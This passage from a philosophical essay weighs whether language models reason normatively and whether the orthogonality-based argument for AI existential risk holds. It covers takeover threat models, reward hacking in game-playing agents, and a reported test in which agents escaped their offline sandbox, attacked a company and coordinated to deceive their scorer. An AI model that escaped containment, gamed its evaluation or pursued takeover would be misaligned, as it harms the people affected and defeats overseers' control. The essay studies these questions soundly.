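The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is about 1.31. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that earn high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier behaviour.

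Human norms clearly affect the model's output through this process, but it is less clear that they bind the model. A ranking records that one answer was better, but not why. When Ben told Ana that the timetable had expired, he gave her a reason that she could apply to other timetables. A toddler who hears "No, that one's cold" doesn't get a reason either, so a lack of reasons doesn't prove that human feedback is the wrong kind of training. But the toddler later learns to ask why, and the normative definition is about that ability.

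Arai and Tsugawa could be right about meaning even if Sambrotta is right about commitment. The sentences in a railway guide imply some things and rule out others, yet the guide isn't committed to anything. Likewise, a model's sentences can have inferential roles in a language people share, whether or not the model is committed to them.

Others make stronger claims for language models. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that any AI system able to play Brandom's game belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its neural network is. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that these models show that many reasoning tasks don't require the symbolic reasoning philosophers once thought necessary.

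Whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that simulates adding two numbers does produce their sum. Drawing a conclusion from premises is like addition, which supports Kempt and Lavie. Making a commitment is more like signing a contract. An actor who signs one on stage produces a real signature but isn't bound by the contract. So a language model could really reason while only simulating assertion. Brandom would resist separating the two so neatly, because he explains the content of reasoning through the practice of assertion.

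### Moves that people have to take up

Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* offers an intermediate view, on which models supply candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness, and only people are accountable for it. If a chatbot displays "The last train leaves at 11:40", nobody is yet committed to the claim. If Ana then repeats it to Ben, she becomes committed to it and has to answer his questions. Fenoglio therefore classifies hallucinations, the false statements that models produce fluently, as text without entitlement rather than as failures of reasoning.

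The philosopher Pete Wolfendale also places models between participants and tools. According to the blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, Wolfendale compares their output to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who meant it, but people can understand it, question it and trace where it came from. For Wolfendale, the difference between people and current models is that people can be asked for reasons and change their views as a result.

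An evaluator could look for Wolfendale's difference, but not Fenoglio's. Fenoglio treats normative standing as a position within a practice, where others can challenge a participant and impose consequences. *Asymmetric Communication* acknowledges that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion. It considers experiments in which researchers insert the representation of a concept into a model's internal activity and check whether the model reports it. Models sometimes do, though unreliably. Fenoglio regards this as a causal link between an internal state and a report, which doesn't make the report a commitment.

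This is a plausible account of responsibility, since a bystander becomes a witness by taking an oath, without gaining any new abilities. It works less well as part of a definition of intelligence. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a normative position. If they did, a model could gain general intelligence because a law had changed, even though its answers stayed the same. The account also treats standing as something people confer, which brings back the problem of the courts that denied slaves a position by refusing to hear their testimony, but were wrong about what slaves could do.

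### Testing whether a model stands by what it says

An evaluator who thinks ability matters can test whether a model maintains a claim throughout a conversation, withdraws it when shown that it conflicts with something else the model accepts, and keeps it when the user objects without giving a reason.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tried part of this on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025, using three prompts in one conversation. Muhammad first asked for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and found four commitments in the answer: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can provide genuine comfort, they carry risks such as dependency, and governments should therefore regulate but not ban them.

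The model was then prompted to reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Its reply made three stronger claims about harm and exploitation but kept the same conclusion, citing the fact that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the model never explained why such exploitation should lead to regulation rather than a ban, or how manipulated users could still be choosing freely.

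The last prompt stated that long-term studies showed AI companions making social withdrawal and mental health significantly worse. The model acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier answer and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort was wrong. Muhammad concludes that the model described how someone should revise their view without clearly revising its own.

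Both verdicts are open to question. The second prompt supplied loaded words and no evidence, so keeping the same conclusion could show steadiness. Muhammad's criticism is strong mainly because the model accepted the stronger claims and then made little use of them. In the third case, the user mentioned studies without naming any. A careful person might also reply "If that's right, I'd have to reconsider", just as Ana looked at the timetable before accepting that it had expired. Muhammad concedes that the standard is strict and the test narrow, and that people often gloss over their own reversals. One conversation with one model can illustrate a type of failure but can't show how common it is.

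Larger tests cover parts of the ability. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on new problems about what people ought to do and what they know. The models generally followed valid patterns of inference, but they were inconsistent on some kinds of normative reasoning and showed biases similar to those psychologists find in people. The problems test whether a model can recognise what follows from a claim, not whether it sticks to a claim of its own.

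Entitlement can also be measured. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's idea that a claim should be no stronger than its support. It proposes scoring a text's rhetorical force separately from its evidence, so that a large gap between the two reveals overclaiming. On this account, overclaiming affects reasoning as well as style, because readers may use an overstated claim as a premise.

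Testing resistance to baseless pressure requires two sets of conversations, one in which the user gives a good objection and one in which the user only insists. Suppose one model withdraws 80 of 100 false claims after good objections, but also withdraws 70 of 100 true claims when the user repeats "You're wrong". A second model withdraws 60 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones. The first model corrects more mistakes, but the second is much better at distinguishing reasons from pressure. A test that counted only justified withdrawals would wrongly rank the first model higher.

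Consistently bad results would be evidence that a model lacks the ability, as the parrot's failure to infer "coloured" from "red" is for the parrot. Good results would be weaker evidence that a model has it, because AIXI could behave the same way if that earned reward. But people also rely on conversation to judge whether a stranger can reason. Someone who accepts that evidence for a stranger but not for a machine should be able to say why, whether because of the machine's training, its lack of feeling or how it works inside. Researchers can investigate some of these differences, whereas a purely positional criterion would make the experiments irrelevant from the start.

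### Whether a checked proof needs a speaker

Machine-checked proofs are an unusual case of giving reasons, because a reader doesn't have to trust whoever produced them. If a model only states a theorem, a mathematician needs some evidence that the model is reliable. If it also outputs a proof, the mathematician can check every step with a program called Lean. If the proof passes, the mathematician can rely on it regardless of the model's record.

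In the lecture *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), Brandom follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman in separating relations between claims, such as implication and incompatibility, from the practice of drawing inferences. On one reading of implication, set out in *taking nonlogical concepts seriously*, it would be incoherent to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, so a person can coherently either accept the conclusion or give up a premise. A checked proof establishes the implication, whoever or whatever wrote it. A mathematician who accepts the axioms and trusts the checker is then entitled to assert the theorem, even if no speaker vouches for the proof.

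If the proof checker Lean accepts a language model's proof, it doesn't follow that the model is entitled to believe the theorem. A program that printed random strings would eventually print the same proof, and Lean would accept it, but nobody would say that the program had a reason to believe the theorem. For a proof of 200 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there are about 10³⁴⁰ possible strings. If only one were correct, finding it would count as about 1,129 bits of optimization power. Language models don't find proofs by trying strings at random, and performance definitions give them credit for this. The normative definition requires more, because a model might write down a good reason that isn't its own reason for believing or doing anything.

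Someone also has to take responsibility for what the proof checker can't verify. Suppose a mathematician writes a conjecture in Lean about all numbers with a certain property, but mistypes the property so that no number has it. The statement is now trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. The proof is valid, but anyone who claims it settles the intended conjecture is wrong. Lean can't detect this error because it only checks the proof against the statement as written.

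Sambrotta's 2023 paper reports that *Nature* and two associations of editors opposed listing ChatGPT as an author because it couldn't take responsibility for its output. But leaving a model's name off a paper doesn't settle whether the model can answer for the work. A better test would be for a mathematician to tell the model about the mistyped property and see whether it withdrew the announcement, kept the proof as a correct proof of something else, and corrected any later results that relied on the conjecture.

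## Whether the argument for AI risk uses two meanings of intelligence

The best-known argument that advanced AI endangers humanity has one premise about how intelligent AI may become and another about what an intelligent AI may want. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
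2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its most favourable reading, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "every star is a ball of hot gas" and "Greta Garbo was a star" don't imply that Greta Garbo was a ball of hot gas.

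In an online discussion with readers, Müller and Cannon confirmed that by the first premise they meant that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control, but they accepted that the argument might not require this. A conclusion about risk needs only a realistic chance that people would lose control. Weakening the premise this way doesn't affect the objection that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence.

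### What Bostrom means by intelligence

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could be paired with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

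The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations are logically possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that a system's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike having power.

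Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, and Υ is one way to measure it. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something "normatively thicker". Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could be excellent at planning, and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, he argues that even if every fully rational agent would recognise objective moral facts and act on them, a highly intelligent agent might lack whatever faculty this requires.

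Bostrom chose this meaning because he wanted to predict what different systems would do. He states it openly, though a follower of Sellars may dislike his use of the word "intelligence". If the argument uses two meanings, the second must come from the other premise.

### General intelligence in the first premise

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon take this to mean more of the general intelligence that humans have. Humans can reflect on their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. An agent with only instrumental intelligence looks for ways to reach its goal but never examines the goal itself.

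Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, what is true of the second may not be true of the first. Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis would then apply to only one part of general intelligence, and that seems right. Similarly, skill at arithmetic may be compatible with any political opinion, but a whole education may not be, since studying history might change someone's politics.

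It is less clear that Bostrom's definition refers to intelligence of the human kind. It compares performance, and Bostrom says it leaves open how a superintelligence would work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly describes the general AI in these scenarios as performing well across a wide range of tasks, which is generality in Legg and Hutter's sense rather than Negarestani's. But people also reflect on goals, and a system that surpasses them in virtually every domain should presumably surpass them at that. So Müller and Cannon's complaint still applies even if one reads the first premise as a claim about performance.

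### Using general intelligence throughout

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If the word means general intelligence, the second premise implies that an agent far better than people at every kind of thinking could still devote itself to making paperclips. They find this hard to believe. A person brought up to value only paperclips could start to wonder whether making them was worthwhile and stop. People weigh conflicting goals and imagine moral progress, and some consider changes that would transform what they care about.

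Müller and Cannon argue that anyone who wants to keep the premise has four options. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do it, might reflect without ever revising a goal, or might revise their goals but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

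But that fact shows only that general intelligence is compatible with revising goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, it is also compatible with keeping them. People with general intelligence pursue very different goals for decades. One reader in the online discussion mentioned Andrew Wiles, who set out to prove Fermat's last theorem, and a Buddhist who seeks nirvana. Müller and Cannon would have to show that enough reflection would eventually lead every such agent to give up bad goals, and human history isn't enough to establish whether it would.

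### Using instrumental intelligence throughout

Müller and Cannon also consider repairing the argument by using "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. They grant that a superhuman system of this kind may be possible but doubt that it would endanger humanity. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go far better than any person but is not a threat to anyone. A chess program deals with 64 squares and has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon call the set of things that a system treats as relevant its frame, and ask how a purely instrumental system could step outside it.

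The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that is told to play as well as possible and works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of being switched off. It might eventually conclude that killing everyone was the safest plan. Müller and Cannon reply that the computer becomes dangerous only because it can look beyond chess, which they consider a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing against a small child can also look beyond chess, and may decide to lose so that the child has fun.

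Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, and his problem remains roughly "fight and stay alive". The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think an AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity.

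Finally, they imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list thoughts it might have. According to the standard argument, it could think "I can win if I bribe my opponent" and "I can't win if someone turns me off", but it couldn't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant would stop before realising that it should reflect on its goals. They call the line between the two groups of thoughts arbitrary.

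A principled place to draw the line, though, is between means and final goals. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. Omohundro's computer takes electricity into account in order to play better chess. Both consider more of the world while pursuing the same end. Even the adult who loses on purpose probably never had winning as a final goal, and just wanted a pleasant afternoon with the child. These examples show that a dangerous system would have to revise its instrumental goals, but not that it would have to be able to question its final goal.

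AIXI is a good test of this because it considers every computable environment, so it isn't confined to a narrow frame, yet it never revises its reward. In the online discussion, a reader offered a version of AIXI with limited computing time as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon's argument. Another reader answered that AIXI can't reason about goals at all, and Müller and Cannon noted that their paper says the same. This answer defends their concept of general intelligence but weakens their argument about frames. If AIXI can take anything that affects its reward into account without reasoning about goals, the two abilities are separable in principle. They may not be separable in practice, because even the time-limited version needs far too much computation to run. A real system has to ignore nearly everything, and might need values to decide what to ignore.

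Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, possibly even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny that the damage would come from general superintelligence, so they think the problem of controlling AI would look quite different. They also allow that they may be wrong, and say the stakes are high enough to justify further work on the argument.

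### Häggström's answers about reflection

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, if it is good enough at achieving goals, needs nothing else to turn the world and everyone in it into paperclips. He then judges each of Müller and Cannon's options.

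| Option | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence by definition has every relevant mental ability that people have |
| It can reflect but wouldn't | Uncertain, and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect but never revise a goal | Nearly true, except in special situations |
| It would revise a goal but not act on the new one | False, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

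Häggström distinguishes final goals from instrumental ones when considering whether a superintelligence would reflect on its goals. In his view, it would think about its instrumental goals constantly, since choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. He is less sure that it would reflect on its final goals. People find it useful to step back and consider their lives from outside, and seem to do this more than other animals, so a superintelligence might do it even more. He admits that this is a wild extrapolation.

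The reply rests mainly on his argument that an AI would rarely revise a final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is how many paperclips each choice would lead to. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the same reasoning to explain why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't switch to thumbtacks. This tendency to protect final goals is called goal integrity. Bostrom stresses that it doesn't extend to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something useful.

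Häggström also replies that the Go player could consider any claim that people can consider, but wouldn't accept all of them. A more intelligent agent is less likely, for example, to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon's list includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, Häggström says, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, the claim is false, and a superintelligence would be right to reject it.

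This depends on the agent's goal determining what the words mean. But in the online discussion, Müller and Cannon explained that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in terms of pleasure and pain, and the Go player could hardly deny that killing everyone reduces human pleasure. A better answer is that it might agree and not care. The philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis this way in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He reads Bostrom as separating intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone else without wanting to do what they recommend.

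### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Häggström's "special situations" are ones in which changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. In his example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it adopts the new goal.

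Miller and colleagues describe how an AI could benefit from changing its own goal. Suppose an AI would gain 100 paperclips from Alice's help, and promises her a reward that would reduce its total by 30. Alice foresees that it could break the promise after she helps and keep all 100, so she refuses and the AI gets nothing. But if it visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of more than 30 paperclips, she can trust it, and it ends up with 70. They think an AI would usually make such changes only if it expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. An AI with no serious rivals would have little reason to make them.

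Bostrom adds that an agent might simplify its goal to save storage space. It might also change its goal because other agents want it to have a different one, or because one of its final goals is to become the kind of agent that values compassion.

Miller and colleagues reject a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But in the promise example, a cleverer AI is more likely to see the advantage of changing its goal. They don't dispute the weaker thesis that nearly every such combination is possible in some environment or other.

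None of these exceptions would satisfy Negarestani. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips, not because it discovers that paperclips are not worth making. In the same way, the hospital manager might have adopted a new policy only because it shortened the waiting list. Even the agent that wants to value compassion is acting on a final goal that it already has.

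### Whether every standard is a goal

Häggström says that an agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and concludes that it will use its present goal. This follows only if an agent has no standards other than its goals, and on the normative view, it has others. Ana applied a standard of evidence when she admitted that the timetable had expired. Häggström could describe this as a goal of having true beliefs, but an agent can drop a goal. According to Brandom, Ana is answerable to the standard because she made the claim, and she would remain answerable even if she stopped caring about the truth.

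The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, by some more fundamental measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that this would show its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. One could say this after any change of mind, however deep, so nothing an agent did could count as evidence that it had judged its final goal by another kind of standard.

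Häggström later concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He thinks the assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them would make the agent act on them. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but he gives it some probability, so it lowers his estimate of the risk.

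Sellars's heirs can also say that standards for judging goals come from the practice of giving and asking for reasons, without claiming that moral facts would compel every powerful system to behave well. Philosophers have long debated whether goals are the only standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), almost everyone agrees that choosing suitable means is an important part of practical rationality, but it is a further claim that practical rationality consists only of this. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for nearly the opposite view, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Häggström takes a side in this debate when he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

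So Häggström's reply does assume what the normative view denies, if it is read as an account of how any agent must reflect. But the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't need an account that covers every agent. An agent that judges every proposal by one fixed goal is enough to show that great instrumental skill can go with that goal. Philosophers who accept the normative definition have little reason to call this agent impossible, since it is much like the winner from the start of this discussion, which they exclude from general intelligence because it can't assess its ends.

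Müller and Cannon face a similar difficulty because they argue that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but they need it to be likely to change the dangerous ones. Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal but says it might have no motive to change it. He then has to explain why people often change theirs. One of his suggestions is that people's true final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers deliberately put a cause above food. His other suggestion is that AI systems' goals may come from a process separate from their reasoning, which may not be true of people.

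Dung also considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence with perfect moral knowledge would behave well, because the view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a system said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who hold this view would conclude that it hadn't sincerely made the judgement, not that such a system was impossible.

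### The timing problem

In the more recent *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that intelligence is instrumental but deny that goal integrity follows. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. They argue that abandoning a goal never violates means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a means that the goal requires while it still has that goal.

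In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't neglect any goal she has by not painting. One critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is necessary to get one.

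Philosophers of practical reason already knew part of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that on one common interpretation, someone who wants an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent again by dropping the end. It adds that not all ways of restoring coherence seem equally rational.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a reader used two formulas to show what is at issue. An agent might choose its actions to maximize either of these sums:

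E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]  or  E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ is the agent's current values, Vₜ is its values at time *t*, and E is the expected value. If Marian maximizes the first sum, she judges tomorrow's wall by today's values, so she will press the button. If she maximizes the second, she can give up the goal. But the reader pointed out that an agent of the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals, so Marian might decide to want the wall exactly as it is.

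Southan replied that the paper doesn't say that AIs will change their goals, only that doing so wouldn't be instrumentally irrational. Southan found it plausible that future AIs will protect their goals for other reasons, for example because developers build them to resemble people in this respect. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow defends part of Bostrom's position, finding that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if they are selected at random.

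The timing problem shows that Häggström's argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future, which is a matter of design. His paperclip maximizer counts all future paperclips by its present values, so the argument works for it. But the objection does little to support Müller and Cannon. Marian loses her goal without finding fault with it, so she hasn't exercised the ability to reflect that they consider part of general intelligence. Southan and colleagues also set ends-rationality aside. As Southan explained, it would be trivial to show that an agent able to choose its ends for reasons might change them.

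### Separating skill from the judgement of goals

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "intelligence" for optimizing within a goal and "wisdom" for judging goals. It cites the orthogonality thesis as evidence that the two differ, though under Bostrom's definition of intelligence they differ almost by definition. In these terms, the first premise is that AI may become so intelligent that people can't control it, and the second is that such an AI could have almost any goal. Both premises now use "intelligent" in the same sense, but whether a system could be that intelligent without any wisdom remains an open question.

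Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that separating intelligence from values brings back the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant among endless possibilities. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to evaluate. A paperclip maximizer that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and endless others. Living things cope because evolution has given them many partly conflicting values that direct their attention. Language models, he says, cope because they learned values along with facts from human writing. If someone asks a model to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human thinking makes that a plausible next step.

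This argument supplies a mechanism missing from Müller and Cannon's point about frames. It shows that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but not that this has to include ethical values. Chess programs also face far too many possible games to check, so they estimate which positions are promising, and their only standard is winning. Human writing also contains more than respectable values. Crime novels are full of plans for murder, and a model trained on them can predict how such plans continue. Heylighen may be right that current language models tend to combine knowledge with ordinary values, but the orthogonality thesis allows for that, since it only denies that the combination is necessary.

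Dung draws the opposite lesson from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, however pointless, and it may become very good at doing so. Programs trained on video games have collected points by circling endlessly instead of playing as intended. In these systems, skill and goal vary independently. But a game is a narrow frame, and Dung leaves open whether developers could use such varied rewards to train a system that solves a broad range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards can produce abilities that broad, the most capable systems will have a narrower range of goals than Bostrom's thesis suggests.

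## What excluding optimizers does to the case for AI risk

Philosophers who follow Sellars deny that a mere optimizer is generally intelligent. They could be proposing a definition of general intelligence, predicting that optimizers will lack certain abilities, or claiming that a real general intelligence would give up monstrous aims. People can adopt a definition just by agreeing to it, but doing so provides no evidence for the prediction or the claim about motives, and both need it.

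### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The danger of AI can be described without the word "intelligence". Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks the word has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the established word but treats "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". He cares about whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever process it uses.

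With Yudkowsky's term in place of "intelligence", the argument becomes:

1. AI systems may come to have far more optimization power than people in most domains, and people may then be unable to control them.
2. Almost any amount of optimization power can go with almost any preference ordering.
3. Under many orderings, the outcomes at the top leave little or nothing for people.
4. Therefore, advanced AI may bring about human extinction.

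"Optimization power" has the same meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity no longer applies. The premises still have to be true.

The premise that power can go with any ordering is the easiest to defend, because a score in bits is always relative to an ordering. Armstrong also argues that highly efficient agents with strange goals could exist in the real world. If AIXI, with its impossible resources, had to design a program that would run on real hardware and make paperclips, the result would be about as good at making paperclips as any real program could be. That program could exist even though AIXI can't. Armstrong finds it extraordinary to believe that even the best real program would be mediocre at some goal, because this implies that a whole society, highly motivated and with a million years to work on the problem, would fail to build an efficient program with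 that goal. Like Bostrom, he allows for a few exceptions, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

The argument depends on an easily overlooked premise about what lies at the top of an ordering. Suppose people survive in 90% of a million possible outcomes, and a system brings about one of the thousand outcomes it ranks highest. It has exerted at least about 10 bits of optimization power. If its ordering has no connection with human survival, people will also survive in about 90% of those thousand outcomes, so the system's power doesn't change their chance of survival. The danger comes from conflict, because people use land and energy that the system could use, and they might switch it off. If this conflict leaves people alive in only ten of the thousand outcomes, and all thousand are equally likely, their chance of survival falls to 1%. Armstrong agrees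 that accumulating power would generally be in an agent's interest, whatever its final goal, though he notes that an AI would stop if it found a better way to achieve that goal.

An optimizer's power in bits isn't enough to establish the premise about control. Natural selection has vast optimization power and has produced antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which kill people without planning to. But natural selection is slow enough for researchers to detect resistant strains and look for new drugs. For people to lose control, an optimizer would have to work faster than they could respond, in many domains, and against opposition.

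Refusing to call such a system intelligent doesn't make it less dangerous. A cruise missile kills people without thinking, and Armstrong points out that nobody expects its trigger to block detonation because people will die.

Words can still affect the danger through how people respond to them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a standard sociology example in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, if a legislature adopted the normative definition and regulated only "generally intelligent" systems, its law wouldn't cover the winner, which succeeds at every task but can't give reasons.

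### Whether a takeover requires a reasoner

The exclusion would be more reassuring if no system outside the space of reasons could do the science, planning and persuasion that a takeover needs. Negarestani argues for something close to this in a passage quoted in *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019). He says a machine needs self-knowledge, of the sort that lets an agent negotiate, persuade, threaten or plot, to have the abilities assumed in stories about superintelligence: autonomy, appraising its values, organising its pursuit of goals and improving itself. On his account, self-knowledge requires a language shared with others.

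Müller and Cannon raise a similar doubt. They suspect that superhuman skill at reaching goals would require understanding the world, including other agents, their intentions and ethical reflection. They cite Roman Yampolskiy, who uses the term "singularity paradox" for the puzzle that people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

But understanding how people give reasons is different from being bound by reasons. Suppose a program phones a bank clerk in the manager's voice and asks for a transfer. The clerk makes the payment because he thinks the manager has committed herself to the request. The fraud depends on that belief, but it works without anyone having made the commitment. Similarly, a laboratory that follows a machine's recipe will get the same molecule whether or not the machine could defend the recipe, and a checked proof supports its theorem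 no matter who wrote it.

But a takeover would need more than isolated moves. The system would have to notice when an assumption had failed, drop the plans that depended on it, and avoid contradicting itself to people who might compare notes. This is much like keeping score in Brandom's game, and perhaps only a sapient system could do it for long. If so, any system able to take over would be sapient, the exclusion wouldn't apply to it, and people's safety would depend on its motives. If sapience isn't necessary, a mere optimizer could take over. The claim about ability is therefore reassuring only while AI systems lack sapience. It would be a useful forecast if sapience were very hard to build, but we can't tell from the definition how hard it is.

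One of Armstrong's arguments suggests that a system could use a reasoner's understanding without sharing its capacity to question goals. He imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. Someone could attach it to a much less capable system with a fixed goal. That system might query the oracle about how many paperclips each of three plans would produce, get the answers a thousand, a million and a billion, and choose the plan that produces a billion. The combination would be superhuman at making paperclips, even if only the oracle understood anything.

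An oracle that could ask for reasons might ask what the questions are for and refuse to answer. Human experts can refuse too, but many don't. Armstrong observes that some people will do extreme things because it is their job, including organising the logistics of genocide. These people could give and ask for reasons, but they still did the work.

Present systems suggest that producing the right moves is enough for a good deal of planning and coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them.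 Sambrotta thinks that language models' assertions bind nobody and would presumably say the same of these messages, but the agents could still act on them. The incident was nowhere near a takeover, but it counts against the idea that machines must participate in the space of reasons before they can conspire.

### What a change of goals would answer to

The remaining claim is that a system able to revise its ends would drop monstrous ones. Negarestani writes that if machines have concepts, autonomy and complex practical reasoning, their ideals "will necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Le infers that we need not fear a malevolent artificial general intelligence. But "susceptible" means only that the ideals could change. Someone susceptible to argument may never hear a good argument, or may be persuaded by a bad one. Whether revision makes a system safer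 depends on the standards that guide it.

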